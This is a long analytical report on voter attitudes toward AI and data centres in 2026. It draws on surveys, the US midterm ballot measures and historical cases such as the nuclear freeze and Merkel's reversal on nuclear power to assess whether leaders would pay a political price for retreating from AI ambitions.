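Voters still put other issues ahead of AI. In June 2026, the ONS (2026), Britain's official statistics agency, found that 88% of adults named the cost of living among the important issues facing the country, 78% the health service and 70% the economy. AI seems to matter more to people when pollsters ask about the future, though those who expect it to become important may still vote on the cost of living. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a separate Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked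 AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security.

Behaviour is another sign of how much people care. Almost a quarter of Britons told Opinium that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop, though most of this group had only cut down. People who have changed their habits may be more likely to change their vote, but they may also exaggerate to pollsters how much their habits have changed.

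The strength of feeling may differ between parties' supporters. In Diffusion's *UK Compass*, voters who have stayed with Labour tend to support the health service sharing patient data with technology companies to improve services, while those who have left Labour tend to oppose it, and more intensely. If attitudes to frontier AI follow the same pattern, a pause by a Labour prime minister could please the voters the party has lost more than it annoyed those who remain. Diffusion also found that the only argument for regulation that appealed to both Green and Reform voters was that it would rein in the power of technology billionaires. This is a different kind of reason from the expert advice that worked so well in the 2014 experiment, and nobody has tested whether it would excuse a broken promise.

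### Continental Europe

Continental Europeans are less hostile to AI than Britons are. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 46% of Britons said AI already harmed society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. YouGov found the same division between English-speaking countries and the rest. Australians resemble Americans. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two-thirds of Australians said AI is moving too fast.

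Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know". In Stephen Chaudoin's trade experiment, a broken agreement mattered most to people without firm views on trade. A German chancellor who abandoned an AI pledge might therefore face more complaints about inconsistency than a British prime minister, even though fewer Germans than Britons object to AI itself.

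Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has already moved some way towards caution on AI, after the European Union spent much of the previous year trying to catch up in the technology and preparing to invest billions of euros in computing power. To Pontiki reports that she endorsed the calls for a pause in her annual speech in September 2026. irtafax gives a milder account, in which she supported more caution and announced talks with leading laboratories and international cooperation on testing and early warning. Voters could find it hard to tell from such different accounts whether she has stepped back at all. They also can't remove her directly, because national governments nominate the Commission's president and the European Parliament elects the nominee.

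### National models and dependence on America

A promise to build a national or "sovereign" AI model is partly a promise of independence. A country that dropped its plans would probably have to rely on American or Chinese systems, and voters might object to that even if they welcomed a slower AI race.

Respondents to Public First's 15-country survey trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, The Next Web reports. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) describes a Pew survey of 25 countries in which people also tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and more trusted the European Union than the United States or China.

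However, only 19% of people outside the United States told Public First that they did not trust an American model. If that is a good measure of how much people fear dependence, most would not be alarmed by a leader who cancelled a national model and bought an American one. It may not be a good measure, because someone can trust an American chatbot with a letter to the council and still not want the health service or the army to depend on it. Trusting a national model also doesn't mean being willing to pay for one. A closer test of the pledge would ask people to choose between paying for a national frontier model and buying access to a foreign one, then spending the savings on something else.

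### An experiment in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between policies whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States each compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

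A safety aim made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, roughly four times the effect of government authority or international scope. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which lowers the average effect. The 12-point effect implies that when the aims differed, people chose safety about 60% of the time. The same calculation suggests that they chose international over national rules only about 53% of the time.

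| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, weakly | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
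| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

The preference for safety in China and India falls just short of statistical significance in the weighted results. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the only countries in the table where people did not prefer international rules. A British or German leader could therefore expect more public support for signing an AI agreement than the American and Chinese leaders, whose signatures would matter most.

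The international proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey did not include a loss of sovereignty. A separate question asked whether respondents would accept some loss of sovereignty to solve global problems, and those who would had a stronger preference for international AI rules. But someone who would share sovereignty over pollution might not let foreign inspectors into a data centre, so this result is only weak evidence about how people would view a treaty on frontier AI.

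The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. Left–right ideology made no clear difference. In an exploratory comparison, highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. If a leader's advisers and friends come mostly from that group, the leader may underestimate how many voters want caution.

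### Hopeful publics and guarded answers

Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines surveys from more than 30 countries. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* warns against generalising from North America and Europe, where most polling has taken place, to other regions.

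Optimism about AI and trust in government could push voters' reactions to a retreat in opposite directions. An Indonesian who expects AI to raise living standards has reason to be disappointed if the government gives up on it, but may accept the government's explanation if they trust it to judge the risks. In Park's model, voters defer to the leader on issues they find complicated, and trust should make them more willing to do so. A leader who steps back would most likely face a small penalty rather than gain a reward.

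In some of these countries, people may not feel free to criticise the government to a stranger, and such caution would inflate declared trust in the government more than any other answer. Agreeing that AI needs regulation is also safe in China, where the state already controls the technology closely, so China's place at the top of the table doesn't show that its people want restraint more than people elsewhere do. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than other respondents did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales.

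The choices between proposals are more trustworthy than the ratings, because a person who likes every proposal still has to choose one. They also give respondents some protection, because someone who picks a proposal led by technology firms could have done so for its safety aim. In these choices, Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government authority of the seven countries and one of the weakest preferences for safety. The preference for government authority is harder to trust, since a nervous respondent would choose the government anyway. The weak preference for safety is less obviously what an official would want to hear, though it is also less certain statistically.

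None of the proposals required a Chinese respondent to say that the government should abandon an announced goal, which would be a much more sensitive opinion. Researchers sometimes measure support for sensitive opinions with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless policies and say how many they support, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% support the sensitive policy. Even if a survey measured public opinion accurately, Chinese leaders don't face voters, and the people who could remove them may hold different views from the public.

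In the conjoint experiment, 53% of the Indian sample failed a demanding attention check. Only 5% had a low level of education, so some of that 5% counted up to 17 times as much as an average respondent. India's figures are therefore a rough guide to the views of Indians who answer online surveys, and even less reliable for the electorate. Neither this experiment nor Public First's 15-country survey included South Korea or any Gulf state.

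### Where a retreat might gain support

The earlier example assumed that a leader who paused would gain 8 points among supporters of a pause and lose 10 among opponents. In Britain, where 51% favour a pause and between 31% and 40% favour continuing, a prime minister who paused would therefore gain between about 0.1 and 1 point from the policy alone. If every voter then deducted even 1 point for the reversal, that gain would disappear. If supporters of the pause deducted nothing, and a good reason limited the deduction to 1 point among everyone else, the result would be between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 0.5.

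A reverse audience cost is therefore possible in Britain, but these shares alone don't make it likely. It would require supporters who felt more strongly than opponents, or a prime minister who could convince people that the manifesto had promised this. In a hopeful country where the British shares were reversed, the policy alone would lower approval by roughly 2 to 2.5 points, and there would be fewer supporters to overlook the broken promise.

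A public that is hopeful about AI might still accept measures short of withdrawing from AI development. People in India were the least convinced that AI needs regulation, yet they preferred international rules to national ones. An Indian prime minister who joined a common set of safety rules while continuing to build AI might lose little support.

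## The 2026 American elections as a test

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans could act on the opinions they had given pollsters. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the large computing facilities that companies use to train and run AI. President Trump has vowed to make America the "AI capital of the world", according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). He was not on the ballot and had not withdrawn the promise, so the results can't show how voters would treat a president who withdrew one. They are better evidence of how much AI mattered to people's votes, and of how voters treated a few state politicians who turned against data centres after promoting them.

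### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters chose to limit data centre development in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them.

| State | Restrictive measures passed | Supportive measures defeated | Restrictive measures defeated |
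|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Illinois | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Maine | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kansas | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New Jersey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nevada | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| North Dakota | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 1 |

Ohio held 21 of the votes. In six of them, voters rejected measures that favoured data centres, including four to rezone land in the city of Wilmington, so some accounts are wrong to say that Ohio passed 21 restrictions.

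The majorities were large. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, reports an average margin of 49 percentage points, with votes for a ban in both strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California. Voters had favoured limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, lists four more measures for December.

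Most of the measures were weaker than their margins might suggest. Only five of the 27 restrictions were full bans. Twelve were partial bans, three were six-month moratoriums, and the rest dealt with matters such as zoning, voter approval and financial guarantees. Nine of the 41 votes had no legal force. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a common method was to cap a facility's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects approved projects. In Ohio, projects with permits or under construction will largely go ahead (WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)).

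In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) warns against reading the results as a national verdict. About half of the contests took place in one state, the measures varied widely, and each concerned a local decision. Gardner does not think the results justify a national ban.

The way the measures reached the ballot supports this caution. More than half began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones, so the votes were mostly held in places where residents had already organised. A town where nobody wants to build a data centre, or where nobody minds one, has little reason to hold a vote. The measures also drew few votes, well under 1% of the number cast in a typical midterm. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counts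 265,967 votes on local restrictions, 77% of them in favour.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. A data centre project was already under way there, and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce revenue and hold back the economy. One small town is weak evidence, but its vote suggests that people may defend a project once they expect to gain from it. If so, a national leader might find it harder to step back from AI in places where companies have already built.

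### A crucial issue for 23%, or the main one for 1%

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CNN published the same two percentages, which probably come from the same survey. But in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, only 1% of respondents said AI was the main driver of their vote.

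These results are compatible. The exit poll asked people to rate an issue that the pollster had named, and a voter could rate several issues as crucial. A question about the main driver allows only one answer, so a voter who rated this issue as crucial could still name a different one.

Suppose 23 of every 100 voters call AI crucial, each of those 23 also calls four other issues crucial, and each is equally likely to name any of the five as their main reason. Only 4 or 5 of the 100 would then name AI. For only 1 to name it, about 22 of the 23 would have to care more about another issue.

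Other issues may have mattered more to voters than AI. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. More than half called government corruption crucial to their vote, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Most voters in the survey named either the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

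A month before the election, voters rated the importance of 16 issues in a survey published as the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh. In the survey, 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, 59% for immigration and 45% for gun policy. AI was very important to 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans.

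The 1% probably understates the influence of data centres. WVXU's reporter found that Ohioans connected them with the cost of living, because people fear the facilities' heavy electricity use will raise their bills. Someone who voted against a candidate over an electricity bill they blamed on a data centre might well have told Cygnal that prices were the main reason, and so would not have been counted as an AI voter.

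The 23% figure probably overstates the issue's effect on votes, because people who have already decided to vote against the governing party can call almost any complaint crucial. The sources also describe the subject of the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to data centres, Mother Jones to AI and data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) to AI data centres. Some of those who answered "crucial" may therefore have been thinking of superintelligence, and others of noise from cooling systems.

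Neither question measures how many people would have voted differently if the issue had not existed, which is what a leader would most like to know.

### How many votes AI could have moved

The exit poll can still put a rough upper limit on the effect. Among voters who called the issue crucial, 66% backed Democrats and 31% backed Republicans, a gap of 35 points. If AI explained the whole of that gap, its contribution to the Democrats' national margin would be

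0.23 × (66 − 31) ≈ 8 points.

If the gap were the same among the 1% for whom AI was the main driver, the contribution would be 0.01 × 35 = 0.35 points. The estimates from the two measures of salience therefore differ by a factor of 23.

A voter who switches from Republican to Democrat changes the margin by two votes, so about 4% of the electorate would have had to switch to produce the 8 points. That is equivalent to more than one in six of the people who called the issue crucial.

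The 8 points should be treated as a ceiling because many of those who called AI crucial were Democrats who would have voted for a Democrat anyway. They widen the 35-point gap without having changed their vote. The real effect is the share of voters who called AI crucial multiplied by the difference between the 35-point gap and the gap that would have occurred without the issue. Nobody knows that second gap, but the result depends heavily on it.

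| Democratic lead in this group without the issue (assumed) | Effect on the national margin |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 points | 5.8 points |
| 20 points | 3.5 points |
| 30 points | 1.2 points |
| 35 points | None |

The effect could exceed the ceiling only if these voters would otherwise have leaned Republican, or if the issue also swayed many of those who called it a major factor.

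The same method gives absurd results for other issues. Boak and colleagues report that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and that about 8 in 10 of them backed the Democrat. If the other 2 in 10 backed the Republican, the economy alone would be worth some 40 points of national margin. Adding corruption would push the total higher, because the method counts the same Democratic votes towards every issue on which those voters were unhappy.

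A better approach is to compare people with similar politics. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes a survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 about data centres and their voting intentions. Of those who opposed local data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

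This is a reason to think the effect was above zero, but it doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote. Trump had loudly praised data centres, so people who had recently turned against him for other reasons may also have turned against data centres. We can't tell from a single survey which opinion came first.

A change over time is a little more informative. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) describes YouGov polling for the Economist. Among people living within about a mile of a data centre, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% in October. The national share rose from 53% to 55%, a gain 5 points smaller. The group polled near data centres is probably small, and new data centres may have changed who was in it between the two polls. Even if the extra 5 points are real, few people live that close to a data centre.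 If they were 5% of voters, the extra increase would add a quarter of a point to the Democrats' national share.

In the CBS News exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

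The Democrats' gains were also broad. They added a net 262 state legislative seats, and two days after the vote Republicans had no net gain in any chamber. About 4 in 10 voters said they had used their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, describes a coalition united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. Such a victory can be explained without AI. AI could plausibly have had a national effect of a point or two, but not one near 8 points.

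A small national effect could still have been larger in one state. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers". If about one voter in forty had switched from Brown to Husted, Husted would have won. Data centres may have changed that many votes in a state with more than 200 projects planned or under construction. But CBS News (2026) found that Brown led among both people who opposed a local data centre and people who rated the economy badly, and many voters must have belonged to both groups.

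### Abbott and Shapiro

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was the candidate who most resembled the leader in the survey experiments, who makes a public commitment and then drops it. In 2025, he said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, as opposition to data centres grew, he ordered a pause on approvals for new data centres to connect to the electricity grid while the state carried out an audit. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, although Texas had not had a Democratic governor for 31 years.

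Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also generally supported data centres. He changed position after his Republican opponent criticised him for being too favourable to technology companies, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). He signed an executive order setting new rules for how the state authorises and oversees data centres, and he won the election.

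In the notation used earlier, both governors are examples of C, a leader who made a commitment and withdrew. There is no B for either, because nobody can know how Abbott would have done if he had kept recruiting data centres. He might have lost more heavily.

Party alone predicts Shapiro's and Abbott's results, since the year was very good for Democrats like Shapiro and bad for Republicans like Abbott. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, also turned against data centres and lost his Senate race. About 2 in 10 Texas voters in that race said inflation had caused them severe hardship, and roughly three-quarters of that group voted for Paxton's opponent, James Talarico. Husted, who had spent years recruiting data centres to Ohio and had voted for tax breaks for their developers, also lost.

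The attacks on Abbott reveal more than his defeat does. In an interview for PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Hinojosa accused him of "backpedaling" and called the change an "election time political ploy". She was charging him with inconsistency, but she wanted him to go further. She said his pause on permits was "in name only" and promised an immediate statewide moratorium. The advocacy group Public Citizen had found that Texas was still issuing some permits after the announcement, and the state then shut down its automatic system.

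A voter who agreed with Hinojosa was punishing Abbott for the original promise, or for not really abandoning it, rather than for giving up on AI leadership. In the experiments, the president retreats completely and nobody doubts it. Abbott retreated only partly, about three months before an election, which reminded people of his old position without convincing them of the new one. A leader who retreats late and incompletely may lose some support from each side.

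The position of Abbott's opponent also mattered. The AI Policy Institute's polling suggested that voters would compare a leader who steps back with the alternative. Abbott faced a candidate with a stricter policy and no record to explain. If his opponent had wanted more data centres, the same pause might have helped Abbott.

These cases have the same selection problem as the historical crises. Politicians seem to have changed position on data centres when the issue was already hurting them, so those who retreated would tend to do worse than those who felt safe enough not to. In Alabama, a Republican candidate for governor dismissed fears about data centres as "bullcrap" in July and was running on strict regulation by October. If such candidates did badly, that would not show that changing position hurt them.

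Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, and six winning governors who had supported moratoriums. They don't say how many candidates with the same policy lost. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so most Democratic policies would have a long list of winners, and this list doesn't show that supporting a moratorium helped.

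A comparison within one party would be more useful. Many Republican candidates for Congress distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction as the election approached, and others did not. Researchers could match candidates from similar districts and compare how far each one's vote fell below the party's previous result. They would also need polls from before each reversal, to see whether the candidate was already losing. If the vote fell less for candidates who changed position than for similar candidates who hadn't, that would be evidence that voters reward a retreat, at least on data centres.

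### From a local building to national leadership

A vote against a data centre in one's own town is weak evidence that the voter wants the country to give up its lead in AI. A survey reported in Talking Points Memo found that 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community. When people were asked to explain in their own words, the most common answer was the environment, mentioned by 28%, followed by quality of life (15%) and the cost of utilities (10%). Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or of the industry. A Harvard poll in April also found local concerns, with many people caring more about the effect on their community than about electricity prices (Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026)).

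Data centres are more popular when people are asked about building them in the country as a whole rather than nearby. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, half of adults supported a plan to build more of them in the United States, including 61% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 49% of those who supported Kamala Harris. Many Americans therefore seem to want the country to have data centres, but not near their own homes. Fewer people have asked for a president to halt construction nationally than for a halt to local projects.

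In the same poll, support for new data centres was lower when the question mentioned Trump. Some of the opposition in November may therefore have been opposition to Trump. If a Democratic president also backed new data centres, that opposition could fade, or Republicans could take it up.

Voters also answer differently when a question names a benefit. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between a candidate who would ban new data centres because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue. They split 41% to 42%. The survey may exaggerate support for building, since 49% of its respondents also favoured a data centre in their own community, far more than in most other polls. Opinion may also have hardened against data centres over the summer. Even so, a campaign in which someone argues for the benefits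 could be much closer than the ballot measures were.

Opposition to data centres is still connected to opinions of AI. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). So the local votes may partly reflect a general dislike of AI. But voters in Ohio did not have to decide whether the United States should fall behind China, and the town of Trenton could ban large data centres without affecting America's position in the world.

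Developers have cancelled planned data centres worth more than $260 billion in 2026, according to figures from the climate news site Heatmap cited by Mother Jones. If enough towns and states refuse data centres, the country could end up with less computing power than its government promised, without any national politician stepping back. Voters might then blame a president for failing to deliver AI leadership while continuing to oppose the data centres it requires.

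The results mainly give a national leader a reason to change where and how companies build. Developers could pay for their own power supply or choose sites farther from homes, and the leader could claim to have listened without giving up their AI ambitions. The National Law Review suggests to developers that projects which fund their own infrastructure may be better placed. These changes might satisfy people who voted against noise and higher bills, but would not satisfy voters who want the technology itself to slow down.

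## Past governments that gave up or kept a contested technology

Past cases can show what happens to a leader in the years after a retreat, which polls on AI can't. But each leader's later fortunes also depended on many other things. Most of the historical research concerns threats of force, but governments have also had to decide whether to keep or give up nuclear weapons, nuclear power and a supersonic airliner.

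### Leaders who dropped a threat

Snyder and Borghard chose the crises in which a penalty for backing down should have been easiest to find, and found little evidence of one. They give four reasons. Leaders leave loopholes in their threats. Voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Voters also worry about national honour whether or not the leader has threatened anything. Authoritarian opponents don't pay much attention to the risks a democratic leader runs at home.

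Their clearest case is Suez. After Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956, Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. They attacked when Egypt refused, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. A month before the attack, 49% of Britons had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had supported it. In December, 53% thought Britain was right to have accepted the ceasefire and 34% would have continued fighting. Approval of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis was 59% in August and 53% just after the ceasefire. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

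Eden's retreat brought Britain closer to the policy that more of the public had preferred. A leader who left an AI race that voters had never supported might get a similar reception. But nobody knows what Eden's approval would have been if he had fought on, and he could blame the Americans for making him stop.

In the Iran hostage crisis, by contrast, Jimmy Carter lost support after a threat he did not fully carry out. Americans had become more willing to use force before he threatened it in April 1980. By June, after a failed rescue mission, 74% rated his handling of the crisis negatively. Snyder and Borghard attribute this disapproval to his weakness and incompetence, because they found no direct complaints about the gap between his threats and his actions. But pollsters did not ask about that gap, which makes the lack of complaints weaker evidence.

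The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers great-power crises from the 1870s to the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that democratic leaders avoid statements that would make it hard to back down, that opponents ignore such statements, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that leaders would have no reason to avoid these statements unless backing down would hurt them. He also pointed to one of Trachtenberg's own cases, the 1911 dispute over Morocco, in which Germany's foreign minister stirred up nationalist feeling and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what Germans considered a humiliating defeat.

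The 1911 case and Suez are compatible if the penalty for backing down depends on what the public thinks of the policy. The German public wanted the government to stand firm, while more Britons had opposed the ultimatum than supported it. Polls on AI restraint would then matter more than the wording of a leader's original promise.

A leader may also avoid a penalty by hiding the retreat. Kennedy ended the missile crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, so voters could not judge that concession. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) discusses a slower kind of concealment. Richard Nixon repeatedly suggested that he would do what was necessary to preserve South Vietnam, but Bronwyn Lewis argues that he and Henry Kissinger wanted only a "decent interval" before it collapsed. Richard Betts, one of the commentators,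 was only half convinced that either Kennedy or Nixon was ready to accept defeat, because planning to withdraw troops is not the same as planning to lose.

A government could give up an AI ambition in the same gradual way. If voters didn't punish it, that would show only that few people had noticed. A secret retreat also wouldn't help a government that wanted a rival to see it stop.

### The nuclear freeze

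The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for today's polls on AI, because a large majority supported restraint for years while the president opposed it. The defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop alone. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in December 1979 Forsberg told these groups the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

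She seems to have been right. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982. These figures measure support for a mutual halt, so they don't show that Americans would have accepted a freeze while the Soviet Union continued.

In the autumn of 1982, ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, with about a third of the American electorate, voted on a nuclear freeze. The freeze won in nine of the states, with Wisconsin voting in September and the other eight in November, and in all but three of the local votes. It passed in New Jersey by 66% to 34%, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. New Jersey's question also proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and human services, which may have attracted some voters who cared little about missiles.

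The freeze votes were a much better test of national opinion than the local data centre measures of 2026, because they covered far more people and asked about national policy. But the New Jersey referendum was not binding, and no state could negotiate with Moscow, so voters risked nothing by supporting the freeze.

Congress was more divided. In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes, according to a history textbook published by Macmillan. Supporters tried again after the midterm elections. In a letter dated 21 March 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983), the writer thanked an anti-freeze campaigner for stopping the movement "in its tracks" in the House. But the House passed a freeze resolution in May by 278 votes to 149, and the Republican-majority Senate defeated a similar one.

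Members of Congress could support the freeze without giving up any particular weapon. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement with a successful rebellion in December 1982, when Congress withheld money for manufacturing the MX missile. But after the House passed the freeze resolution, it voted in the same month to release money for developing and testing the missile. Politicians may treat an AI pause the same way, voting for a general statement and then funding the next data centre.

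President Reagan campaigned hard against the freeze. He said it would leave the country vulnerable to nuclear blackmail, and in November 1982 he claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that, according to FBI and CIA officials, there was no evidence of Soviet control.

Still, 39% of respondents in a poll for TIME agreed with the accusation that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders. If support for the freeze in that poll was close to the 72% average, at least 11% of Americans supported the freeze while believing that its leaders had been duped. Reagan had damaged the campaigners' reputation without reducing support for their policy. An opponent who called an AI pause a gift to China might likewise discredit its campaigners without reducing support for the pause.

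In 1984, the Democrats included the nuclear freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states with about 59% of the vote. If the freeze was as popular among voters as it had been in the 1983 polls, at least 31% of voters must have supported it and voted for Reagan. That would be more than two-fifths of the freeze's supporters and more than half of Reagan's. The economy was growing strongly, and most of these voters evidently had reasons to choose Reagan that mattered more to them than the freeze.

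### Whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy

Reagan may have moved towards public opinion before people voted, so the result does not prove that he could ignore it. Robert McFarlane, who later became his national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had considered the movement a potential threat in the 1984 election. Senators announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and in April Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

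Wittner argues that the pressure also changed what Reagan did. In autumn 1983, as protests spread in the United States and Western Europe, Reagan told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the two governments negotiated large cuts. Gorbachev said that antiwar movements had influenced his own thinking.

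Other historians give the movement less credit. It had faded by Reagan's second term, when the main agreements were reached. In March 1983, Reagan had also announced a plan for missile defences, which let him promise safety from nuclear war without accepting a freeze. *The Other Eighties*, a history published by Macmillan, takes the middle position that the movement failed to turn its popularity into concrete policy but had more influence than popular accounts suggest.

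The evidence that the movement changed Reagan's language is stronger than the evidence that it produced the treaties. His language changed within weeks of the Senate announcement, and officials have said they were worried about the election. The treaties came years later, after a change of leader in Moscow that alone could explain them.

Either way, Reagan is B in the earlier notation, a leader who had promised to build up and carried on. His victory shows that B can win even when a large majority favors restraint. It doesn't show how many votes he lost by carrying on, or whether he would have won more by agreeing to a freeze. His softer tone may have protected him, and a leader who promised to win the AI race could try the same by talking more about safety without slowing development.

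### Merkel's reversal on nuclear power

Angela Merkel abandoned her own policy on nuclear power. In autumn 2010, her government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by up to 14 years, delaying a phase-out that a government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed into law in 2002. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused the disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and temporarily shut the seven oldest reactors.

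Merkel gave a reason similar to that of the president in the 2014 experiment, who backed down after receiving new information. In the Bundesregierung's *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #15/11* (2011), she said that she had always supported nuclear power, but that safety planning had proved inadequate even in a highly developed industrial country. Nobody in the experiment suggested that the president was making an excuse. According to PRI (2011), however, Merkel's own economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders in private that the moratorium was a political ploy, and a newspaper obtained the minutes.

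Many voters agreed with him. In a survey reported by The Local (2011), an English-language news site, nearly seven in ten called her announcements "pure electioneering". The head of the polling firm Forsa said the moratorium had very clearly hurt her party, the Christian Democrats (CDU).

On 27 March, the CDU lost power in Baden-Württemberg, where it had led the government since 1953. The Local reported that the CDU won 39% of the vote and its coalition partner, the Free Democrats, 5.3%, while the Greens won 24.2% and the Social Democrats 23.1%. According to a survey cited by the Polish research institute OSW (2011), 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former Free Democrat voters switched to the Greens. These 148,000 people were about 3% of the roughly 5 million who voted. If all of them had stayed, the governing parties would have won by 47.3% to 44.3% instead of losing by the same margin.

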